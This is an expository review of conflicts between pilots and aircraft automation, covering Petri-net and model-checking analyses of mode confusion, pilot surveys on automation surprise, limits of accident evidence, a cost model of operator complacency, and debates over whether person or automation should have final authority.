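A transition can fire only if every place with an arrow leading into it holds enough tokens and the event associated with the transition occurs. Firing removes tokens from those places and adds tokens to the places that the transition's outgoing arrows lead to. Let *M*(*p*) be the number of tokens in place *p*, and let *in*(*p*, *t*) and *out*(*p*, *t*) be the numbers that transition *t* removes from *p* and adds to it. Then *t* can fire only if *M*(*p*) ≥ *in*(*p*, *t*) for every place, and afterward each place holds:

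*M*′(*p*) = *M*(*p*) − *in*(*p*, *t*) + *out*(*p*, *t*)

Suppose an arrow runs from the place "leveling off" to a transition, and another runs from the transition to the place "holding altitude". The transition is triggered when the aircraft reaches its target altitude. If there is a token in "leveling off" at that moment, it moves to "holding altitude". If "leveling off" is empty, the event has no effect, even if a token arrives there later.

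A transition is dead if it can never fire again. Pizziol and colleagues call this a deadlock, although the word more often means that no transition in the net can fire. A program can find dead transitions without information about what the places represent.

### The MD-88 that did not level off

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA described several cases in which crews deviated from their assigned altitude. Rushby (2002) details one of these cases in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

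The crew had abandoned an approach and leveled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet on the autopilot panel, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the selected altitude. The captain also chose vertical speed mode and set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet, the captain switched to airspeed mode, in which the autopilot climbs at whatever rate keeps the speed constant.

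Three seconds later, the autopilot switched to capture mode to begin leveling off. Because it was now carrying out the capture, it also disarmed the function. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode.

| Event | Capture armed? | Mode controlling pitch |
|---|---|---|
| The captain selects 5,000 feet and a climb rate | Yes | Vertical speed |
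| The captain selects airspeed mode | Yes | Airspeed |
| The aircraft nears 5,000 feet, and the autopilot changes mode | No | Capture |
| The captain turns the vertical speed wheel | No | Vertical speed |
| The aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | No | Vertical speed |

In the Petri net, the transition to altitude hold can fire only if there is a token in "capture armed" or "capture mode". When the autopilot began leveling off, it moved the token from "capture armed" to "capture mode". This would normally be harmless, but the captain then turned the wheel, which emptied "capture mode" too. When the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, the transition could not fire, and the climb continued.

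The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," then pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle. The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet. The captain was wrong, because capture had armed and begun before the turn of the wheel canceled it. A moment earlier, the same turn would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet.

According to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, an outline of the case, the pilot wanted to level off less abruptly and checked the altimeter, climb rate and mode display before reaching for the wheel. The mode changed while the pilot's hand was moving. A clearer display would not have prevented the action, because nobody can react to a new label in a tenth of a second, but it might have helped afterward. The only sign that the aircraft would not level off was a window on the mode display that had gone blank, and the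 crew had roughly ten seconds to notice it before passing 5,000 feet.

### Ressac in the rain

In July 2011, the French aerospace laboratory Onera was testing the planning software of an uncrewed helicopter called Ressac. The flight plan had three phases: start to waypoint alpha, alpha to beta, and beta to gamma. A pilot at the ground control station could follow the helicopter's progress on a display. A safety pilot could take over at any time with a switch that cut off the automation, but the onboard software received no information about the switch's position.

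Pizziol and colleagues model the software and the human operators as two linked halves of a Petri net. The episode unfolded in five steps:

1. Ressac was flying toward alpha, with tokens in "phase 1" on both sides.
2. It began to rain, and the safety pilot took control. The operators' half of the net moved to manual flight, while the software's half stayed in automatic flight.
3. While bringing the helicopter in to land, the safety pilot unintentionally flew it over alpha. The software registered the waypoint and moved to phase 2.
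4. The software sent a message that should have moved the operators' half to phase 2 as well. That transition could fire only in automatic flight, so the message was lost.
5. The rain stopped, and the safety pilot restored automatic flight. Ressac headed for beta, while the operators expected it to continue to alpha.

The operators thought the helicopter was malfunctioning and "began to panic". About a dozen other team members were present, and nobody interpreted its behavior correctly.

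The software had no record that a person had taken over, and the people did not know that the plan had advanced. Ressac's design allowed a change of phase only in automatic flight, but the rule could not work because the software had no way to detect manual flight. The people present had no apparent doubt about who was flying, so this case supports what Moray and Inagaki say about faulty models more than what they say about unclear responsibility.

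A person looking at the net can see that "phase 1" for the operators contradicts "phase 2" for the software. A program could detect this only if the modeler had listed every contradictory pair, and Pizziol and colleagues consider such a list hardly possible. Without one, the program can still detect that the operators' transition to phase 2 is dead, because the message that triggers it will not come again.

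### Hidden transitions

In the general pattern, two agents both need to know the state of a device. In a sound design, one transition moves both agents' tokens from state 1 to state 2 together. A faulty design also has a hidden transition that moves only one agent's token. Once the hidden transition fires, the joint transition can no longer fire because one of its tokens is missing, and the other agent's model is stuck in state 1.

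Ressac fits this pattern closely, but the MD-88 fits less well. In the MD-88 case, the autopilot's sequence was the one that got stuck, after an action by the pilot, and the display did show the autopilot's change of mode. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) later distinguished hidden transitions, which give the pilot no feedback, from unseen ones, whose feedback the pilot misses. It also described two variants, one in which the automation cancels a pilot's action without the pilot noticing, and one in which a pilot's action also changes a second setting that the pilot is not thinking about.

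Designers can remove the hidden transition, so that the agents change state only by a joint decision, or they can inform the other agent when it fires. On Ressac, the software could wait for an operator's confirmation before it advances the plan, or the ground display could inform the operators by recording a waypoint even during manual flight.

A joint decision is not always possible. When an aircraft exceeds its speed limits, the autopilot disconnects without waiting for the pilot to agree, because it cannot fly the aircraft outside those limits.

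Informing a person may also fail, because people can miss or misread a message. Pizziol and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a "pseudo-firing", after which the person's token may be in any of several places, depending on whether the person understood the change, missed it, or took it to mean something else. A conflict can make a person more likely to miss a message. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which a conflict absorbs the operator's attention, the operator neglects alarms, and the resulting gaps in awareness lead to more conflict.

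In *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026) propose that every transfer of authority between a central computer and an autonomous vehicle end with an acknowledgment. They classify deadlocks by whether nobody has authority, a transfer is incomplete, or the parties are acting on incompatible information. In their one simulated scenario, two vehicles approached a transfer point that the central computer wrongly listed as ready. Under fixed authority, neither could finish its task. When authority passed to the nearer vehicle, it used its sensors to correct the record, and both finished. An acknowledgment from a pilot would be weaker evidence than one from software, because a person can acknowledge a message without understanding it.

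### Modeling the pilot's beliefs

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) includes the operator's mental model in the formal model. Bredereke and Lankenau rigorously define mode confusion as a mismatch between the machine's observed behavior and the user's mental model, and classify its causes.

Rushby's 2002 paper applies the approach to the MD-88. The imagined pilot believes that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot disarms it. Rushby wrote this belief and the autopilot's logic as two state machines, which are lists of possible states and the events that lead from one to another. A program then ran them together through every possible order of events, checking whether the pilot's model showed capture as armed exactly when the autopilot had capture armed or was in capture mode.

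This kind of exhaustive search is loosely called model checking. The search took 0.24 seconds to find a three-step failure: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears its target altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed mode. Essentially the same sequence occurred in the simulator.

The method was also useful for checking repairs. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had analyzed the same case by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. In the repaired design, Rushby's program found that selecting altitude hold during the climb would disarm capture, contrary to the pilot's model. After Rushby changed that, the program found another surprise, in which pressing the capture button again while the aircraft was leveling off would disarm capture but not stop the leveling off. After one more change, the program searched all seven possible states and found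 no error.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed. When the pilot checked an indicator light before every action, the program found no surprises from those actions. But the model treats checking and acting as one step, so nothing can change between them. In the simulator, the mode did change in that interval. The repaired logic makes that change harmless, but a similar gap could matter elsewhere.

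Pizziol and colleagues object that Rushby's approach requires assumptions about what pilots believe. Rushby argues that a plausible model, based for example on training materials, is enough to find designs that make errors more likely. The Petri net approach itself assumes that pilots understand the autopilot's logic and what its feedback means. It is therefore suited to finding changes that pilots miss, while Rushby's approach can also examine mistaken beliefs about how the automation works. Neither approach provides evidence of what real pilots believe.

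### A test with ten pilots

To test their method, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot and searched a Petri net model of it for conflicts. They found three automatic transitions that could become dead. Ten light-aircraft pilots, with 55 to 12,000 hours of experience, then flew a 15-minute simulator scenario that included all three.

In the first, the pilot had to level off below another aircraft, but the speed came within 5 knots of the limit and the autopilot began a climb to slow down. In the second, a jet stream briefly pushed the aircraft over its speed limit, which disconnected the autopilot just before it leveled off. In the third, the aircraft neared its speed limit while descending. The autopilot responds to high speed by climbing, but the target altitude was below the aircraft, so it leveled off instead.

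| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Pilots who noticed | Pilots who resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of leveling off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected near the target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Leveled off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

These counts come from the results for individual pilots. The paper's abstract puts the number who missed the unwanted climb at eight, not seven.

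Instruction alone was evidently not enough for the pilots to understand the autopilot in every situation. They knew they would face unusual situations, had practiced all three kinds of autopilot behavior during an hour of training, and had explained the autopilot's logic correctly. Yet only one said afterward that he had understood the third situation, and the others thought the autopilot had failed.

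The results also show that the formal model cannot rank conflicts by severity. All three transitions had the same form in the net, but pilots handled the disconnection far better than the others. They said they had been watching the altimeter closely at that point, but had been busy entering instructions from air traffic control during the unwanted climb.

The experiment is a limited test of the method. It included no transitions the model had classified as safe, so it cannot show how well the model separates dangerous transitions from harmless ones. Every pilot met the conflicts in the same order, and workload differed from one conflict to the next. During the first conflict, the display showed the autopilot's new climb rate in red. The model classed this transition as a problem partly because Pizziol and colleagues had assumed that pilots would miss the climb rate.

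A model used at the design stage cannot determine whether a particular pilot has noticed a particular change. *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems* (Pizziol, 2013) proposed an extension to detect conflicts during operation. As Pizziol and colleagues later described it, when a pilot makes an apparent error, the program searches for an earlier message that would make the action reasonable if the pilot had missed it. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (2018) uses a logic of knowledge and belief to make a similar inference. It analyzes an accident in which ice probably blocked an airspeed probe, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost some of its protection against stalling. The pilot then pulled the nose up aggressively, which the paper attributes to a mistaken belief that the protection was still active. The paper calls this the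 only explanation, but a startled pilot might also pull up without any belief about whether the protection was active.

### What the modeler has to know

A formal search covers only the transitions in the model. If the modeler does not know about a state change the automation can make, the search cannot find a conflict that depends on it. Pizziol and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their method finds every conflict.

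Researchers can now learn some of the missing transitions from recorded behavior. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs a system under varied conditions and builds a state machine from the results. The researchers tested it on an industrial autopilot benchmark and a network security system. When a program set the categories for numerical inputs, the state machines were on average 49% smaller and 42% more accurate than when experts set them. The learned model of the autopilot identified the conditions under which the autopilot met its requirements for reaching an altitude. However, the method models only the machine, and it can miss rare states because it learns only from recorded runs and the researchers stop collecting runs when no new states appear.

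Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, consider people much harder to model than machines, which engineers design themselves. The result of verification can depend on which human model is used. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a formal model of a pilot and an automated system in which the pilot always responds to an alert about an unreliable sensor. When the researchers allowed the pilot not to respond, the combined system violated two of its requirements.

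In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) learned the human model from a simulation of a driver's perception and decisions. The learned model had 13 states and 52 transitions. Another program calculated from it when the automation should accept the driver's choice of acceleration, give a hint, or brake. This strategy is guaranteed to keep the car from overtaking the one ahead only if the driver behaves as the learned model does, and the study included no real drivers.

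Models of this kind also leave out much of the physics. Rushby deliberately omits speeds and climb rates and represents only changes of mode, which keeps the search small. Such a model of the Toulouse test flight could show the autopilot's change of mode, but not the excessive pitch that followed. It would also omit the stabilizer's movement at Nagoya, which happened without any change of mode.

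## What the aircraft evidence shows and how far it reaches

Extensive evidence shows that pilots are often confused by autopilot modes. Contests for control appear to be much rarer, and their frequency is hard to estimate. The few that investigators have examined show in detail how a contest develops, but not how often pilots have the same misunderstanding without consequences.

### The official reviews

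After the Nagoya crash, the FAA formed a human factors team with members from NASA and European aviation authorities. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), covered the highly automated airliners of Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. Members read accident reports, research, and accounts that pilots had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and they met with manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations. They did no experiments. They heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type in the study, so the problem was not limited to one manufacturer. According to Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament, the team made 51 recommendations.

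Several findings support the idea that a control station can leave responsibility unclear. On some aircraft, a mode button lit up when a pilot selected the mode, whether or not the mode had engaged. Pilots also sometimes flew by hand while the autothrottle controlled speed, which some airlines encouraged to keep pilots in practice and others discouraged. The team accepted this practice where it matched the manufacturer's intentions, but warned that it could make it harder to tell who or what was controlling the aircraft.

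The team also found misunderstandings on both sides. Pilots had the most trouble with the modes that manage climbs and descents, yet some airlines gave little or no training in them and expected crews to learn during regular flights. Designers and regulators had assumed that a pilot in difficulty would turn the automation off, but some crews turned it on. At Bucharest in 1995, for example, the crew of an A310 tried to engage the autopilot while recovering from an extreme bank. The team concluded that the assumptions about pilots needed to be reassessed.

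*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by an FAA-sponsored working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, later updated this work. It draws on 26 accidents, 734 ASRS reports from 2001 to 2007, a set of major incidents, interviews, and observations of ordinary flights. The group found that mode confusion was still occurring and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene.

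At least 16 of the 26 accident reports identified an error in flying by hand. These errors tended to occur in the same accidents as difficulty taking over from automation, automation behavior that was not apparent to the pilots, and poor understanding of the automation. This pattern is consistent with pilots' misunderstanding of the automation contributing to accidents. It does not establish cause, because the same accidents also tended to involve inadequate training and poor coordination between the pilots, either of which could lead to both confusion and poor handling.

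A smaller, more recent review also found multiple causes. Read and colleagues (2020), as summarized in *User Centered Design (VII)*, analyzed 16 investigation reports on automation-related accidents from the United States, Canada and Australia, from January 1997 to June 2018. The most important factors were the pilots' awareness of the situation, their decisions, operating procedures, the design of the automation, and the airlines' rules for using it. These factors interacted, so a pilot's misunderstanding was usually only part of the explanation.

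### Mode problems and true contests

The FAA's 1996 team listed 24 accidents and incidents, from 1972 to 1996, as examples of trouble between crews and automation. The table sorts them by what happened. Helsinki is in the first row because the Japanese investigators of the Nagoya crash described the Helsinki captain pushing against the climb, a detail the team's list omits.

| What happened | Events | Number |
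|---|---|---|
| Pilot and automation gave opposing commands | Helsinki 1989, Moscow 1991, Tahiti 1993, Nagoya 1994 | 4 |
| Possibly opposing commands | Paris 1994 | 1 |
| The crew overlooked or misused a mode but did not oppose the automation | Miami 1972, Gatwick 1988, Boston 1989, Bangalore 1990, San Diego 1990, Strasbourg 1992, Manchester 1994, Toulouse 1994 | 8 |
| Other problems, such as ice, faulty instruments or lost position | The remaining events | 11 |

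The team chose these events as illustrations, so their proportions are weak evidence of how common each type is. But the list shows that mode problems often occur when the crew and the automation are not competing for control. Before the Strasbourg accident, A320 crews had twice confused a descent angle with a vertical speed. As at Strasbourg, neither crew was working against the autopilot. At Gatwick in 1988, an aircraft almost landed three miles short of the runway. At San Diego in 1990, a pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of three degrees, and the crew caught the error after descending well below the correct path.

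In the Miami accident, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 were preoccupied with an apparent landing gear fault when a light force on the control wheel disengaged altitude hold without their knowledge. They did not hear the altitude alert, and the aircraft crashed. This was almost the reverse of Nagoya, where a much greater force on the controls failed to end an automatic function.

A misunderstanding leads to a contest only if the automation is set to do something different from what the pilot intends and stays active when the pilot acts against it. A contest can also begin without a misunderstanding of the automation, as on the 737 MAX flights, where it began with a false sensor reading.

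A conflict may also last longer if the crew keep trying to solve the problem instead of changing their approach. Pizziol and colleagues point out that an airworthy aircraft can crash if its crew persist with a minor conflict instead of switching to a more direct way of controlling the flight path. One pilot told ASRS that both crew members were "engrossed in trying to figure out" the automation before they turned it off and flew by hand.

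### How often automation surprises pilots

In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts report a survey answered by 200 Dutch airline pilots with a median of 7,500 flying hours. When asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", 180 reported such an event. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker (2017) used some of the answers to compare two explanations of why surprises happen.

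Pilots experienced about three surprises a year. Half of them flew 28 or more flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise per 110 flights. About one surprise in ten put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude, or about one such event per pilot every three years. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, only one reported damage to the aircraft.

Many of these events were minor. One pilot explained that programming a new approach can make the aircraft turn back toward the start of that approach, which is understandable but briefly startling. The figures suggest that almost all surprises end harmlessly, but they do not show how many surprised pilots then worked against the automation, so they cannot be used as a rate of conflicts over control.

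The first of the two explanations, by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes surprises mainly to complacency: operators trust the automation too much and stop checking it properly. The second, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, attributes them to the difficulty of making sense of a complex situation, in which operators keep their existing interpretation until the evidence against it becomes too strong. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the answers fit the second explanation better, for three reasons:

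- **Trust:** 59% of the pilots said the surprise had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale. De Boer and Dekker expected a large drop if complacency was the cause.
- **Discovery:** 89% noticed the problem themselves, 7% learned of it from an alert and 5% from the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker argued that complacent pilots would have depended more on alerts and colleagues.
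- **Causes:** Pilots more often blamed a malfunction, a wrong input or a lack of knowledge than too much trust.

The evidence on causes is weaker than it first appears, because the reported percentages do not all appear to be shares of the same total. Pilots could choose more than one cause, and they gave 315 for the 180 events. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots blamed a malfunction in 63% of events, a wrong input in 24% and a lack of knowledge in 19%. The paper gives 12% for too much trust, but this is 38 of the 315 answers, which is 21% of events. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, as it appears to be, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

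The figure for malfunctions also depends on interpretation, because the survey did not check whether the equipment had actually malfunctioned. De Boer and Dekker assume that most of these "malfunctions" were systems working as designed that the pilots had misunderstood, since aircraft systems are highly reliable. If they are right, the figure would strongly support the idea of faulty models and fit with the simulator pilots who thought a correctly working autopilot had failed.

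Another, simpler explanation for the high rate of self-discovery is that pilots can only describe surprises they eventually noticed. The survey therefore omits mode errors that nobody noticed, which are the errors complacency would be most likely to produce. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that voluntary participation and self-reporting may have biased the results, particularly the estimate of how common surprises are.

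### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports cover only flights that went wrong, so a feature that is common in them may be just as common in all flights. Observations cited by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group show that only one flight in ten follows the plan the crew originally entered in the computer. Even if changing the plan were harmless, about 23 of 26 accident flights would include a change, and an investigator who looked only at the accidents might conclude that changing the plan was dangerous.

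Advice based on accidents can have the same flaw. A 1993 Boeing study concluded that having the pilot at the controls follow procedures could have prevented more accidents than any other strategy it examined. The FAA team pointed out that the study did not count the accidents that crews may have prevented by departing from procedures.

Successful corrections are also largely missing from the record. A pilot who feels the column resist, disconnects the autopilot and lands normally may never mention it. The 2013 working group found very few sources of data on occasions when pilots or controllers overcame a problem, even though the aviation system relies on them to do so. Skilled crews could make a confusing design look safer than it is by compensating for it. The misunderstandings behind a crash could also be common and usually harmless.

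Researchers cannot turn a number of events into a rate without knowing how often pilots are exposed to the hazard. The four contests in the table took place between 1989 and 1994. Traffic figures in the 1996 report suggest that airline jets made roughly 80 million flights in those years, which would mean one known contest per 20 million flights. But many of those aircraft had autopilots that a pilot could not oppose for long, and some contests probably went unrecorded. A more useful rate would be contests per thousand occasions when a pilot pushed against an engaged autopilot, but the number of those occasions is unknown.

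The working group cautioned that the frequency of incident reports does not represent the frequency of events. *User Centered Design (VII)* mentions about 105 ASRS reports related to automated cockpits from 1988 to 1995, while the working group examined 734 from 2001 to 2007. The two sets were selected differently, and pilots decide for themselves whether to report an event, so the larger number does not show that problems became more common.

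Hindsight is another problem. Investigators know how the flight ended and which instrument reading mattered, so the correct action can seem obvious to them, though the 1996 team noted that it was clearly not obvious to the crew. Hindsight especially affects claims about what pilots believed. Flight recorders can establish where the stabilizer was at a given second, but the working group warned that investigators usually cannot reconstruct intentions and decisions with much confidence. They can easily reason in a circle by inferring from a pilot's wrong action that the pilot misunderstood the automation, then using that misunderstanding to explain the action. The Nagoya investigators avoided this by leaving several explanations open.

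Accident reports are still good evidence of how a conflict over control can happen. One well-recorded flight is enough to show that a pilot and an autopilot can move the elevator and stabilizer in opposite directions, though not how often they do. When the same thing happens on several flights with different crews, one pilot's unusual behavior is a less likely explanation.

Incident reports usually come from people who can say what they intended, although the reports rely on memory. Simulator studies include pilots who succeed and pilots who fail, and researchers can ask both what they believed. In an experiment by Pizziol and colleagues, most of the ten pilots misunderstood at least one autopilot action. No accident had drawn attention to these pilots, so their misunderstandings are harder to dismiss as a product of hindsight. However, the researchers deliberately created the difficult situations,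 so the results do not show how often such misunderstandings occur on ordinary flights.

Waiting for better statistics is also risky. The 1996 team repeatedly heard the argument that a design feature must be safe because it had not caused an accident. Before Nagoya, that argument would have applied to the A300-600's go-around mode, since earlier struggles between pilots and the autopilot had not ended in a crash. The team recommended collecting data on such warning signs and on errors that crews had caught. Major US airlines were due to begin exchanging safety data on January 22, 1996, but the exchange did not take place, mainly because of legal concerns. By 2013, according to the working group, airlines and regulators were collecting much more data from flights.

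### When is an operator complacent?

Investigators often describe a pilot who misses a change in the automation as complacent. In "Attention and complacency", Moray and Inagaki argued that this judgment requires a standard for how often the operator should have checked. An operator with several things to monitor cannot watch all of them constantly, and checking a very reliable system too often takes attention from systems that need it more. A missed fault therefore does not by itself show that the operator checked too rarely.

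Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency also assumes that some standard of optimal attention exists. Under Moray and Inagaki's argument, the term "complacency" could have a meaning, but only after someone has worked out that standard. De Boer and Dekker go further and argue that such terms explain nothing and only blame the operator.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what such a standard could look like. Suppose an operator checks an automatic system every *T* minutes. Each check has a cost *c*, because it takes attention from other work. Faults occur at an average rate of *λ* per minute, and each minute that a fault goes unnoticed costs *d*. Faults give no alarm, and a check always reveals them. On average a fault begins halfway between two checks, so it remains unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes. The total cost per minute is:

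*C* = *c*/*T* + *λdT*/2

The first term falls as checks become less frequent, while the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/*λd*)

Suppose each check carries a penalty of 1 unit and an unnoticed fault carries a penalty of 120 units per minute. If the system has one fault per 100 hours (6,000 minutes), the best interval between checks is √(2 × 6,000/120), or 10 minutes.

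| Minutes between checks | Cost of checking, per hour | Cost of unnoticed faults, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1.2 | 31.2 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 24 | 25.5 |

An operator who checks every 10 minutes is checking as often as the standard requires. Yet 80% of faults will go unnoticed for more than two minutes, because only faults that begin in the two minutes before a check are found sooner. If one of the faults that went unnoticed for longer causes an accident, an investigator could easily mistake good monitoring for complacency.

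The table also shows that small departures from the standard matter little. Checking every 5 or 20 minutes is only a quarter worse than checking at the best interval. An operator who checks every 40 minutes is a better candidate for the label, and one who checks every 2 minutes is too suspicious of the system.

Greater reliability justifies fewer checks, but not in direct proportion. If faults became 100 times rarer, the best interval would be 10 times longer, or 100 minutes. Signs of trouble justify more frequent checks. If they gave the operator reason to expect a fault about once an hour, the best interval would fall to one minute.

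The standard can therefore help judge real cases. The captain of the China Airlines 747 in 1985 knew that an engine had lost power, so checking the instruments only as often as in normal cruise was no longer enough. Failing to look at the attitude indicator for most of a minute is hard to defend under almost any reasonable standard. But looking away from the mode display for a few seconds during an uneventful climb may be sensible, even if the mode changes then.

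A standard for a real cockpit would be much harder to calculate because pilots monitor many instruments whose readings are related, they learn from what they see, and some faults become dangerous suddenly. Researchers would also have to agree on how serious an unnoticed fault would be. Without such a standard, they can report how often pilots looked at a display and what they missed, as the eye-tracking study of 747-400 pilots did, but they cannot infer complacency from the misses alone.

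### Beyond airliners

The 1996 team believed its findings also applied to business and commuter aircraft. Applying them to other vehicles requires more care. Airline pilots are trained professionals who usually work in pairs and often have time to correct a mistake, while a driver may be alone, with little training and only a few seconds to act. The rate of contests for control in airliners is therefore weak evidence of the rate in cars or ships.

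*User Centered Design (VII)* suggests that systems that learn from experience may surprise operators more than conventional automation, because their behavior is less predictable. This is a forecast based on how the systems work. The same review lists mode confusion, low engagement and overreliance on automation among the causes of fatal crashes involving self-driving cars. All three also appear in the cockpit evidence, but low engagement and overreliance are more likely to make a driver fail to intervene than to cause a conflict over control.

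## Who should have the final say

On the aircraft that crashed at Nagoya, a pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator but not its control of the stabilizer, so neither had the final say over pitch. Designers can avoid this kind of split by always letting the person's command prevail, or by letting the automation's prevail in certain situations.

### The human-centered position

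Charles Billings of NASA and David Woods argued for the first policy as part of what they called human-centered automation. In Billings's version, the operator bears ultimate responsibility for safety and therefore has to be in command. To command effectively, the operator has to be involved, well informed, and able to understand what the automation is set to do, and the automation needs information about what the operator intends.

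On Sheridan's ten-level scale, Inagaki treats the human as having the final say only up to level 5, because at level 6 the automation acts if the person is distracted or too slow to object.

Similarly, the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) point out in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that if the human must always be in control, a car is not allowed to brake on its own.

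A practical argument also supports the human-centered position. Computers can fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. If a computer is allowed to take over whenever its program calls for it, the operator has to watch for unwarranted takeovers in addition to doing the original job.

Laboratory studies of whether people or computers should switch automation on gave mixed results. In a 1991 experiment by Hancock, Arthur and Caird, participants managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to hand over a second task. But in 1993, Harris and colleagues found that tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to. A year later, they found that leaving the decision to people might be less beneficial when workload could change abruptly. People seem to use this authority well when they have enough time and energy,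 but they often lack these in an emergency.

### Situation-adaptive autonomy

Inagaki's alternative is situation-adaptive autonomy, in which final authority may pass between the person and the automation depending on the situation. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) used a probability model of a large supervised system whose operators might distrust a warning or misunderstand the situation. Inagaki concluded that designers should not insist on human control in every case, especially where safety is at stake.

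The argument holds even when operators are careful and clear-headed. Inagaki and Sheridan note that an operator can understand a situation completely and still have too little time to act. They doubt that it is wise to blame the operator in such a case merely because the design gave the operator all the authority.

Inagaki, Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh tested the idea on a simulated heating plant. Thirty computer science students kept the temperature steady while dealing with leaking and broken pipes. The right response was to send a repair crew for a leak and shut the plant down for a break. The computer's messages about which had occurred were correct 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group. In manual mode the computer only gave advice, while in adaptive mode it could send the crew or shut down the plant without being told to.

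Inagaki reports the results in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999). Manual mode had far more accidents than adaptive mode. The adaptive mode also lost less fluid after severe faults, whether or not the messages were reliable. But people lost less fluid after small faults, especially when the messages were reliable, and Inagaki concluded that people were still needed to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. The experiment therefore supports dividing authority by the severity of the fault, at least for students running an unfamiliar plant.

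The best division also depends on the designer's goal. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant, comparing levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 put the least mental workload on the operator.

### The rejected takeoff

Inagaki's most detailed argument concerns an engine failure during takeoff. Under the standard rule, the pilot aborts the takeoff if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise continues and then makes an emergency landing. V1 is roughly the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and stay on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue with a failed engine and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway.

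The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide, and pull back the throttles. According to figures Inagaki cites, pilots abort about one takeoff in 3,000, and about one aborted takeoff in 1,000 ends in an overrun accident or incident, or about one overrun per three million takeoffs. In 58% of the overruns, the pilot aborted above V1. Pilots could have avoided 80% of all the overruns by continuing the takeoff or stopping correctly.

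Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, gives the fullest account of the model. Its assumptions are:

- The alert can be false.
- The pilot may mistake a false alert for a correct one or the reverse, or may hesitate and reach no judgment.
- A "trustful" pilot who hesitates treats the engine as failed, while a "distrustful" pilot treats it as working.
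- A wrong or late decision leads to one of three losses: a liftoff that should not have happened, an unnecessary abort, or an overrun after an abort above V1.

The expected loss is the average cost of a decision-maker's errors once an alert has sounded. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its cost:

*L* = Σ *P*(outcome | alert) × cost(outcome)

Inagaki compares this loss for an automated system and the two kinds of pilot, at four stages of the takeoff.

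| When the alert comes | Who can begin stopping by V1 | Expected loss, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and automation | Distrustful pilot, trustful pilot, automation |
| Below V1 but near it | The automation, and a pilot who does not hesitate | Distrustful pilot before trustful pilot; the automation's place varies |
| Almost at V1 | Only the automation | Distrustful pilot before trustful pilot; the automation's place varies |
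| Even closer to V1 | Neither | Automation, distrustful pilot, trustful pilot |

An example with invented numbers shows how the order can reverse. Suppose 80% of alerts are correct. The pilot believes a correct alert 95% of the time, judges it false 2% of the time and hesitates 3% of the time. The pilot believes a false alert 30% of the time, recognizes it as false 50% of the time and hesitates 20% of the time. An unnecessary abort or a wrong decision to continue counts as 1 unit of harm, and an overrun counts as 100.

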